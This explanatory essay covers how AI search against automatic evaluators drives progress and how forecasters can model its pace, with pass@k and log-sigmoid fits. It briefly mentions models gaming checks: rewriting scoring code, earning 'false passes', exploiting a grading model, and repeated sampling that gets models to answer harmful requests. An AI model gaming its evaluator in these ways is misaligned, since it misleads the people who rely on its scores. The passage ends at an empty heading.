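# How fast AI progresses on tasks that can be checked automatically, and what limits the pace

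## How search against an automatic check works

For some problems, a computer can test a proposed answer without human help. For example, it can time a sorting routine or confirm that a formal proof follows the rules of logic. When such a test exists, an AI system can work on the problem by organised trial and error. A language model, the kind of AI that writes text and code, proposes a solution, called a *candidate*. A separate program, the *evaluator*, runs or inspects the candidate and scores it. Each such check is an *evaluation*. The system uses the scores to decide what to keep and what to try next. This repeated proposing and scoring is called *search*. Because nobody has to read the candidates during the search, it can go through thousands or even millions of them.

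Google DeepMind made the method widely known with FunSearch, published online in December 2023 and in *Nature* in 2024. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to find a larger "cap set" in eight dimensions than any previously known. A cap set is a set of points on a grid three points wide with no three in a line, and theirs had 512 points. FunSearch could rewrite one short Python function and drew about a million samples from its model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. By 2026 the method had become ordinary engineering, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*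 (2026) describes uses from chip design to software that corrects DNA-sequencing errors.

### One cycle, with circles in a square

The first exercise in Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve tutorial is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size, and they may touch but not overlap. The code is short enough to follow line by line.

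A candidate here is a program that computes 26 centres and radii, and the search starts from one called the seed. Google's seed puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it, sixteen in an outer ring and the last in a corner. The packing is poor because the outer ring is wider than the square, so the program moves that ring's centres back to 0.01 from the edge, where no circle can have a radius above 0.01.

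The cycle starts when the system sends the model a prompt containing the current program and its score. The model writes a new version, perhaps one that moves the outer circles inwards. It can change only a marked part of the file, which excludes the scoring code, so it can't raise the score by rewriting the test.

Next the evaluator runs the new program and checks the output. Each circle must lie inside the square, which takes four comparisons per circle. For overlap, Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, gives a condition that every pair of circles i and j must meet:

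(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

Here x and y are the coordinates of a centre and r is a radius, so the centres must be at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. If every condition holds, the score is the sum of the radii. If one fails, Google's evaluator returns minus infinity and a short explanation of the fault. The explanation goes back to the model so that later proposals can avoid the same fault.

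Then the system keeps or discards the candidate. Sander's own system, a script of about 400 lines on a home PC, uses the simplest method. It works on 12 packing problems at once, each with a different number of circles, and a new program replaces the old one only if it raises the total score. Either way, the script records the idea and its outcome in a history, and the next prompt contains the best program and the last 12 ideas. AlphaEvolve keeps many programs in a database, including some that are not the best, and each prompt gives the model one program to modify and others as inspiration. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, where the model supplies the mutations and the evaluator tests their fitness.

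The tutorial's early candidates typically score between 0.8 and 1.0, and its default run stops after ten evaluations. The best packing known before AlphaEvolve scored 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. Getting from the tutorial's scores to the record mostly takes many more repetitions of the same cycle.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking a packing of 26 circles takes 104 comparisons with the edges and 325 between pairs, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Finding a good packing means choosing 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) that constrain one another. Small adjustments soon lead to one of a great many arrangements that no further small adjustment improves, even though a quite different arrangement may be better.

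Romera-Paredes and colleagues place many mathematical problems in this class, including NP-complete optimisation problems. A computer can score a solution to one of these quickly, but most researchers believe, without proof, that no fast method of solving them exists. In the eight-dimensional cap set problem, the space of possibilities has around 3^1600 members, a number with more than 760 digits. But to check a set of 512 points, a program only has to go through 130,816 pairs and look up whether the one point that would complete a line with each pair is also in the set.

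An evaluator of this kind only ranks candidates. It can show that 2.635 beats 2.634, but not whether 2.64 is possible.

Ranking is enough, though, for computing power to take over work that would otherwise need human judgement. A model that is wrong almost every time is still useful if the evaluator can reject the failures with little computation. FunSearch typically ran 15 samplers, which draw proposals from the model, alongside 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. A person spending one minute on each of FunSearch's million samples would need about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. People still have to judge beforehand whether the task has a fast and faithful enough test, and decide what the evaluator measures. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the score as a stand-in for true quality. Where the two differ, the search can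 produce *false passes*, candidates that score well without doing what the user wanted.

### The four inputs

How fast the sum of radii increases depends on model strength, memory, parallelism and evaluation throughput. Google's tutorial lets users adjust some of these factors through settings for the mix of models and the number of candidates in progress at once (four by default).

*Model strength* is how likely one attempt is to solve the task or improve on the best candidate so far. It depends on the state of the search as well as on the model. In Sander's run, Claude Fable 5.1 made 14 proposals, and eight of them became the new best program. Four came in the first five proposals and only one in the last five, since a good packing is harder to beat than a poor one. AlphaEvolve combined two models, a fast one to supply many ideas and a stronger one to supply occasional better ones.

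*Memory* is what the search carries from earlier attempts to later ones. In the packing run, it consists of the best program, the scores and the 12 most recent ideas. A search can also run without memory. In a method called best-of-N, the model makes many independent attempts from the same starting point and the system keeps the best one. When Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Akhbari also distinguishes memory within one run from memory that carries over to the next. Without the second kind, each new search has to rediscover what the previous one found.

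*Parallelism* has two dimensions. Width is the number of attempts running side by side, and depth is the number of successive steps in each. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods at up to 40 independent starts and 200 steps per start, or 8,000 proposals per method. On circle packing with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the expected score was 2.547 from a single start and 2.623 from the best of forty. With EvoX, another of the methods, it rose from 2.614 to 2.636. These differences show how much a single run depends on luck. They don't show that width is a better use of compute than depth, because the wider runs took forty times as many steps. Depth takes time, since a step that builds on the previous result has to wait for it, however many machines are free.

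*Evaluation throughput* is the number of evaluations completed per unit of time. Sander's script tests a candidate on its 12 problems six at a time, with a limit of two minutes each, so an evaluation takes at most four minutes and the PC can complete at least 15 an hour. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on a pipeline for training machine-learning models, where testing a candidate is presumably much more work. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the search covered nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about 12 an hour. Testing in stages can increase throughput further, and AlphaEvolve has an option to run the harder tests only on candidates that did well on the easier ones.

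At any given moment, one of the four inputs is usually the *limiting input*, the one whose increase would speed up progress most. Sander's run took about eight hours, but its 14 evaluations, at four minutes each, took no more than one hour in total. A faster PC would hardly have shortened the run, but asking the model for several proposals at once might have.

### Search and reinforcement learning

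The same scores can also serve to train the model. Search leaves the model as it is: a packing program that scores 2.5 goes into the next prompt, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, stay put. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so that programs like the one that scored 2.5 become more likely in future. If θ stands for the weights and R for the score, the basic rule is

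θ_new = θ + η ∇E[R]

which means a small step, of size η, in the direction that raises the average score E[R] fastest.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both search with a model whose weights stay fixed. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that on a hard problem the model should also learn from its attempts. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a good average, while a new record needs only one outstanding candidate. Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore favours the highest-scoring attempts in training. A run makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, updates the weights after every round, and costs around $500. In a contest to write fast code for Nvidia's H100 chip, its best program ran in 1,161 microseconds, against 1,371 for the best human entry.

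Other work combines search and training in different ways. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, which avoids the expense of retraining the much larger model that writes the solutions. In *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of successful searches. The trained models then found solutions to new problems that the original models had missed.

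A forecaster needs to know whether a system only searches or also trains its model. In pure search the model doesn't change, so all the improvement is in the candidates and the memory. With training, model strength changes too, and the result from Ye and colleagues suggests that some of the gain carries over to the next problem.

### The forecaster's question

In Sander's run, the model raised the total over the 12 packing problems from 59.39 to 59.98, a gain of about 1%, overnight and for $27.72 in model fees. The paper's title refers to ten broken records, but the seed program had already beaten all ten before the model made its first proposal.

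A straight-line forecast would have been wrong even in this small case. The first five proposals cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the total. The remaining $22.76 added 0.02, though at the earlier rate it would have added another 2.6.

A forecaster can improve on a straight-line projection by following several steps in order. The forecaster first decides whether the task has an evaluator fast and faithful enough for a large search, then runs a small search and measures how the score grows with attempts and time. Next, the forecaster estimates the four inputs and uses the estimates to identify the limiting one, then checks whether the high scores are genuine and whether the estimate fits what comparable searches have achieved. The last step, worthwhile only after the others, is to project forward to a date when models are stronger and computing is cheaper.

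## Deciding whether a task can be searched at scale

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to score a candidate in circle packing, but most tasks that people would like to automate are harder to judge. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

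Wei's list was meant for training, but a forecaster can use a similar list of five tests for search. The evaluation should be fast, cheap and faithful to the goal. It should give partial credit, and a program should be able to copy the setting and replay it. Few tasks pass all five tests without changes, but developers can often fix a failure, so the tests mostly indicate how large a search is practical.

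### Speed and cost

Checking a short formal proof passes the speed test because a computer can do it in a second or so. An archaeological dig fails because one excavation takes years. Running a small program passes the cost test, while a particle collider experiment fails because each run costs more than a million dollars. Tasks usually pass both tests or fail both, but a car crash test passes on speed because it takes a fraction of a second, and fails on cost because each run destroys a car.

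A 2025 forum post set thresholds of less than one second and less than one cent per evaluation. It listed pure mathematics and software as meeting both, and AI research as possibly meeting both. Spaceflight misses the time limit because each launch takes years of planning. A cloning experiment in biotechnology costs about $100, ten thousand times the cost limit, and an evaluation at the collider costs a hundred million times the limit.

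These limits, which the post used to simplify an argument about faster models, are too strict as an entry requirement. Sander and Klarna both ran searches that took minutes per candidate. A better test is the time per evaluation multiplied by the number of candidates the search needs. With 150 evaluators, as in FunSearch, a million candidates would take just under two hours at one second each, but 23 days at five minutes each. A search that needed only 5,000 candidates would finish in under three hours even at five minutes each. Since stronger models tend to need fewer candidates, a task that is too slow or expensive to search today may become practical with the next model, even with the same evaluator.

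### Faithfulness to the goal

An evaluator is faithful if the candidates it scores highly are the ones people wanted. Formal proof checkers come closest to this. When a checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The main remaining risk is that someone translated the original problem into the wrong formal statement.

Software is a less clear case. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, accepts a repair if it passes the project's tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that many of the repairs that passed were still not good enough to add to the project's code.

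Office work is a clearer example of a task that can't be searched at scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on an OpenAI benchmark, while the effects on the economy remained muted. It attributes this gap to automatic grading, which restricts benchmarks to clean, closed tasks, whereas real workflows are messier. Slow adoption by companies could also explain some of the gap. Still, forecasters will often face the problem Epoch AI describes, because a program can rarely score every part of a job.

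When no fixed rule can check an answer, developers often ask a second language model to grade it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues list law, healthcare, chemistry and business among the fields where rule-based checking doesn't naturally apply. They warn that the grading model has to be strong, and that the model in training may learn to exploit it. In a search, the grader's mistakes would let wrong answers pass.

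### Partial credit

A score gives partial credit if it rises as candidates get closer to the goal. Writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, clearly has such a score. In the H100 contest that TTT-Discover entered, every microsecond saved improved the score.

Splitting a large number into its two prime factors fails one of the five tests, because a wrong guess gives no information about where to look next. One multiplication checks a proposed pair without error and with almost no computation, but a guess that is one digit away from a true factor scores the same as any other wrong guess. Guessing therefore doesn't work, even though the task passes the other four tests. One repair is to search for factoring programs instead and time each one on smaller numbers, so that faster methods get better scores.

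One researcher showed how much the choice of score matters by giving the same task to 12 models released over three years. Each model had to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety, in which two programs debate which digit a picture shows. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that sees only six pixels. A correct reproduction needs a trained judge and a procedure that chooses the debaters' moves by looking ahead.

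Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and most succeeded from then on, so pass-or-fail grading makes the improvement look sudden. The researcher also counted how many of 14 listed requirements each attempt met. By that count, the models improved from GPT-3.5 onwards, three years before the pass-or-fail results changed. Some of the later failures were very close to passing. In one, a missing minus sign made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one. A pass-or-fail evaluator would give that program the same zero as GPT-3's attempt, which went wrong while still trying to build the digit classifier.

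This is a single task with three attempts per model, and another person might have drawn up a different list. The example is still useful because a search that starts with only failed attempts needs a way to choose which one to build on. It also suggests some caution about calling a task uncheckable. This task would have looked unsearchable in 2023 mainly because the models were weak. The earliest models' attempts were all so far from correct that even the 14-part list would have been little help in ranking them.

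### Copying and replaying the setting

The last test comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. His essay discusses why AI agents have improved more slowly at operating websites and apps than at coding, even though the results are usually easy to check. For example, it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop.

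Coding can be searched at scale because the task can be copied. A developer can take a program's source code, remove a feature and put the rest in a self-contained software environment. A thousand agents can then each try to write the feature in an identical copy. Agents can't attempt Amazon's checkout at that scale, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Identical copies also make scores comparable, because when every attempt starts from the same place, a difference in score mostly reflects a difference between candidates. On a live site, prices and stock change between attempts, so a better result may be luck. Comparing attempts is much harder when the task is building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result can take months or years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see its effect.

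Patel is mainly concerned with training, but he also gives other reasons for the slow progress. Models see much less good visual data than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) of their limited context. He doesn't measure how much each cause matters. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write accurate copies of applications such as Gmail and Slack, a prediction that developers can test. They can already build such copies themselves, but it takes a lot of labour.

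A copied site passes the replay test but is less faithful than the real site, because an agent may learn quirks that only the copy has. Many repairs involve a similar tradeoff. A simulation runs faster than the laboratory experiment it replaces but leaves things out, and a checklist gives more partial credit than a verdict but may reward the wrong items. A forecaster should therefore repeat the faithfulness test after any repair.

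### The dispute over less checkable tasks

People largely agree that AI is improving fast on tasks that pass these tests, but disagree about how it is doing on other tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

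The first group's evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

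The logs show a lot of poor judgement. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When the team repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw nearly all the same failures.

The models' limited ability seems to have been at least as much of a problem here as evaluation. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and their own AI review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews also raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later, so the agents had a rough but informative evaluator. They needed to change direction in response, but they added caveats instead.

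Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge both limits in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and add that their own known position in the debate could have influenced the work. The experiment also can't show that the chasm is growing, because it measured the gap only once, in 2026.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's "time horizon" with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This suggests the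 gap is widening, but the evidence covers only four months. Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than how easy it is to check, so the ratios can't be attributed to checkability alone.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that his opponents confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. His best example is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and Redwood compares the scores. The models have improved steadily for three years and, if the trend continues, will match the experts in the first half of 2028. In legal work, GPT-5.4 could complete none of the tasks in one demanding benchmark in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. Todd also cites a test of "research taste", which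 rewards models for designing experiments that get good results with little computing. Scores on that test began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. He explains the general progress by arguing that verifiability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work when checking is harder, though they take longer, and some of what models learn on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

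METR's latest results partly support both sides. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are compatible with Todd's trend, which also puts models below the experts until 2028. The two sides disagree about how quickly the gap will close.

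Todd makes a good case that models are improving at tasks that many people call unverifiable, but that doesn't mean anyone can run a large search on them. The Redwood benchmark works because experts have already scored its arguments, and a search would produce new arguments that have no scores. Once a model matches the experts, it might be able to grade new arguments quickly and cheaply. Conceptual work would then have an evaluator, perhaps as early as 2028, although a large search might still find arguments that the model scores too highly. Until then, forecasts for conceptual work have to rely on the trend across successive models, because there is no search curve to extrapolate.

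### Five kinds of task compared

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical cases. Training experiments are the hardest to rate, because they range from a few minutes on a small model to months on a large one. Searches tend to use the short runs. Kirgis and colleagues list several such searches, including Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and a fixed measure scores each trial.

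| Task | Fast | Cheap | Faithful | Partial credit | Can copy and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Yes, usually seconds | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Weak, unless intermediate steps count | Yes |
| GPU code | Yes, seconds to minutes | Yes, given access to the chip | Mostly, but tests can miss errors | Yes, running time | Yes, with small variations in timing |
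| Training experiments | Minutes to months | Only for small models | Partly, since gains on small models may not carry over to large ones | Yes, the model's error falls gradually | Yes, apart from random variation |
| Live computer use | Usually minutes | Mostly, unless it involves real purchases | Yes, when the outcome is clear | Some, if intermediate steps count | No, except on copied sites |
| Laboratory work | No, hours to months | Rarely | Good for the quantity measured, weaker for its eventual use | Often, when the result is a measurement | Partly, with new materials each time |

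## Measuring how results grow with attempts and time

Once a task has a usable evaluator, a forecaster can run a small search and plot the results against the effort spent. The shape of the curve depends on whether each attempt starts from scratch or builds on earlier ones. Independent attempts are easier to analyse, but even with them an early trend can be badly misleading.

### Independent attempts

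Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, about 693 attempts give an even chance of a solution, because 0.999^693 is almost exactly one half. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Every further 693 attempts halve the chance of failure, so the chance of failing a single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

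For a set of tasks, the corresponding measure is *coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out that putting the average success rate into the formula above overestimates coverage. For example, if each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, the average success rate is 10%. The formula then gives 65% coverage after ten attempts, but the expected coverage is actually 45%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes.

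Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per task in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the software-repair benchmark, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time reached 43% with one attempt. Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, but the Pythia family of models solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

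These gains are useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. On a set of mathematics word problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues instead chose the final answer by majority vote or with a grading model, the score improved by less than one percentage point over the same range.

### Why a set of tasks improves slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that failure on each task fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average over the tasks fell much more slowly, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor. Coverage therefore approaches 100% more slowly than the results on individual tasks might suggest.

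The hardest tasks cause the difference. Suppose a set has four equal groups of tasks, with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Ten attempts per task solve about 19% of the set, a hundred solve 43%, a thousand 68% and ten thousand 91%. Each tenfold increase solves nearly all the remaining tasks in one group and many of those in the next.

Real task sets have a spread of difficulties rather than four levels. After k attempts, the model has solved most tasks with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. Suppose that the density of p near zero behaves as C p^(b−1), where C is a constant and a smaller b means more very hard tasks. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and averaging that over the tasks gives

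unsolved share ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The integral runs from zero to infinity, and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for fixed b. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives this short form of the derivation. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the results implies a density of this shape.

At b = 0.3, ten times the attempts halves the unsolved share, because 10^0.3 is about 2. A search that leaves 40% of the tasks unsolved after 100 attempts would leave 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. At b = 1, which describes tasks spread evenly over all values of p, ten times the attempts would cut the unsolved share to a tenth.

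Not every set has such a tail of hard tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried repeatedly to make models answer harmful requests, every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts on one of the models, Llama 3 8B, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states both cases as a theorem, with the faster decline when very few tasks have p near zero. If the model can't solve some tasks at all, the success rate levels off below 100%.

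### Predicting beyond the attempts made

A forecaster who has made n attempts at a task and seen c successes can estimate pass@k directly for any k up to n. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, out of the n made, that contain a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one success in 16 attempts, the estimate of pass@4 is 25%. For k above n there are no such groups, and the forecaster has to assume something about the tasks.

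The usual method is to plot coverage on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in it. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. For example, if the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.2/k^0.1, the first tenfold increase in attempts cuts it from 100% to 24%, but the next two cut it only to 13% and then 10%. A line fitted to the first ten attempts would therefore be far too optimistic.

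Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They also give the hardest tasks more attempts, since results at large k depend on those tasks. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per task much more accurately than the older methods did.

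The extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed distribution, though. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task generally don't determine pass@k for k greater than n, however many tasks there are. Suppose 40% of the tasks remain unsolved after 16 attempts each. If all the tasks are equally hard, 160 attempts each will leave about 0.01% unsolved. If 40% are impossible and the rest are easy, 160 attempts will still leave 40% unsolved. Counting how often the model solved each task helps to distinguish such cases, but with 16 attempts the counts can't separate a task with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt from an impossible one.

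Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' data to calculate how much uncertainty remains. With 16 attempts per task, the highest failure rate at k = 1,000 that fitted the counts was 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the task set. On one set, the beta method understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. With 64 attempts per task, the range on the two mathematics examples shrank to about 3%. These ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, so real ones would be wider. Even so, a forecaster with a fixed budget should probably make more attempts at fewer tasks.

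Tasks with a graded score, such as circle packing, need a slightly different method because the goal is to predict the best score among many attempts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal curve to only the highest scores in a small sample and uses it to predict the best score in a larger one. If all the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 attempts is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above and the best of 10,000 is 3.85 above, so each tenfold increase in attempts again adds less than the one before.

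### Attempts that learn

None of these formulas applies directly to a search like AlphaEvolve's, where the chance of success changes as the system builds on earlier candidates. The largest set of measurements for that case is *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that the Chinese technology company ByteDance released in July. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, which took human experts an average of 57 hours each.

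An agent can test its work in its own workspace any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback. The system also scores the workspace at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the curve of scores over time doesn't depend only on when the agent submits. ByteDance gave each of five models three 12-hour runs on every task. That adds up to 24,120 hours. The study used roughly 38,000 hours in total, and longer runs and side experiments presumably account for the rest.

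Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic axis:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, on a scale from 0 to 100. Smax is the score the curve approaches, tmid is the time when it reaches half that score, and β sets how steeply it rises.

ByteDance derives the formula by treating a task as a network of small pieces of score. Pieces that the agent has already earned help it to earn others, as when a program that runs at all makes debugging possible. Let x be the share of the attainable score earned so far. Progress is then proportional to x, the work available to build on, and to 1 − x, the part still to earn:

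dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

The solution is log(x / (1 − x)) = β log(t / tmid), which rearranges into the formula above. Time enters as a logarithm because of a further assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of material to search, so each new level takes several times as long to reach as the last.

This is a plausible account of how such a curve could arise, but three other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line against the logarithm of time fitted clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.717 points. The evidence for a slowdown at long times is therefore stronger than the evidence for the log-sigmoid in particular.

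ByteDance also tested whether the curve could forecast later scores, fitting it to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average and predicting the remaining 5.5. The typical error was below one point for all five models. This is useful, but the test was fairly easy because the best score so far can never fall, and the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the least accurate, perhaps because service interruptions became more common in the second half of its runs.

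*EdgeBench* lists conditions under which the law can fail. A task may have a bottleneck that blocks everything after it. The tasks in a set may reach their midpoints at very different times or improve at very different speeds. The network of score pieces may also lack the self-similar structure that puts time on a logarithmic scale. Smax applies only to the range of times used in the fit, so it isn't an absolute limit on what the model can do.

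### A worked fit

The formula is easy to fit by hand, because it can be rearranged as

S / (Smax − S) = (t / tmid)^β

The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still to gain. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12 hours. If Smax is 55, the ratio rose from 39.0/16.0 = 2.44 to 51.3/3.7 = 13.9, a factor of 5.69, while time grew by a factor of 6. The exponent is therefore β = log 5.69 / log 6 = 0.97, and tmid is about 0.8 hours. These values reproduce all six published scores to within 0.3 points.

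| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 | none |
| Fitted score | 39.0 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 53.0 |

The fit predicts about 53 at 24 hours, so a second 12 hours would add less than two points. A straight line through the same six scores, plotted against the logarithm of time, would predict 57. But a straight line would mean equal gains from each doubling of time, and later doublings added less: 6.7 points from 2 to 4 hours, 4.1 from 4 to 8, and 3.2 from 6 to 12.

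The guess of 55 for Smax matters more the further ahead the curve is extended. If Smax is 54 or 57 instead, and the curve still passes through the first and last scores, the predicted score at 24 hours is 52.7 or 53.6, respectively. At 72 hours the predictions are almost two points apart, at 53.6 and 55.5. The fit is therefore good enough to predict the score after the next doubling of time, but it gives only a rough idea of the eventual ceiling.

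### Smooth averages and uneven tasks

Forecasters usually care about a single task, and results on one task look quite different from the average across all 134. In one of the benchmark's tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after feedback had shown that one component was lowering the total. The agent raised its score on that component from 64 to 89, which added about seven points to the overall score.

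In an average over 134 tasks, a seven-point jump on one task raises the curve by only about 0.05 points. The average rises steadily because different tasks jump at different times. Coverage also climbs smoothly with the number of independent attempts, even though the model either solves a given task or doesn't. Both curves reflect the mix of tasks as much as the model, so a forecaster can't expect any single task to follow them.

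*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how predictable single runs are. Language models and standard curve-fitting methods were given the first 5 to 20% of a research agent's run and used to predict the rest. A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than assuming the run's score will stay where it is. On 47 tasks, the forecasters' skill scores were between −0.11 and −0.05, slightly worse than assuming no change. They kept predicting gains during long flat stretches. Adding a description of the task made GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts worse.

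Several runs of the same task were more informative than one. Given the first 20% of every run, the two strongest language models predicted the median final score with a skill of about 0.33, but a simple statistical baseline did equally well. The models were better than the baselines at ranking tasks by how much scores would still improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking. In a separate comparison, its correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight.

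Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with ByteDance's forecast, which used more than half of each run and averaged over every task. For a single task, it makes sense to start several runs and forecast their median. With only one run, the current best score works about as well as any other forecast.

### How the token budget changes the result

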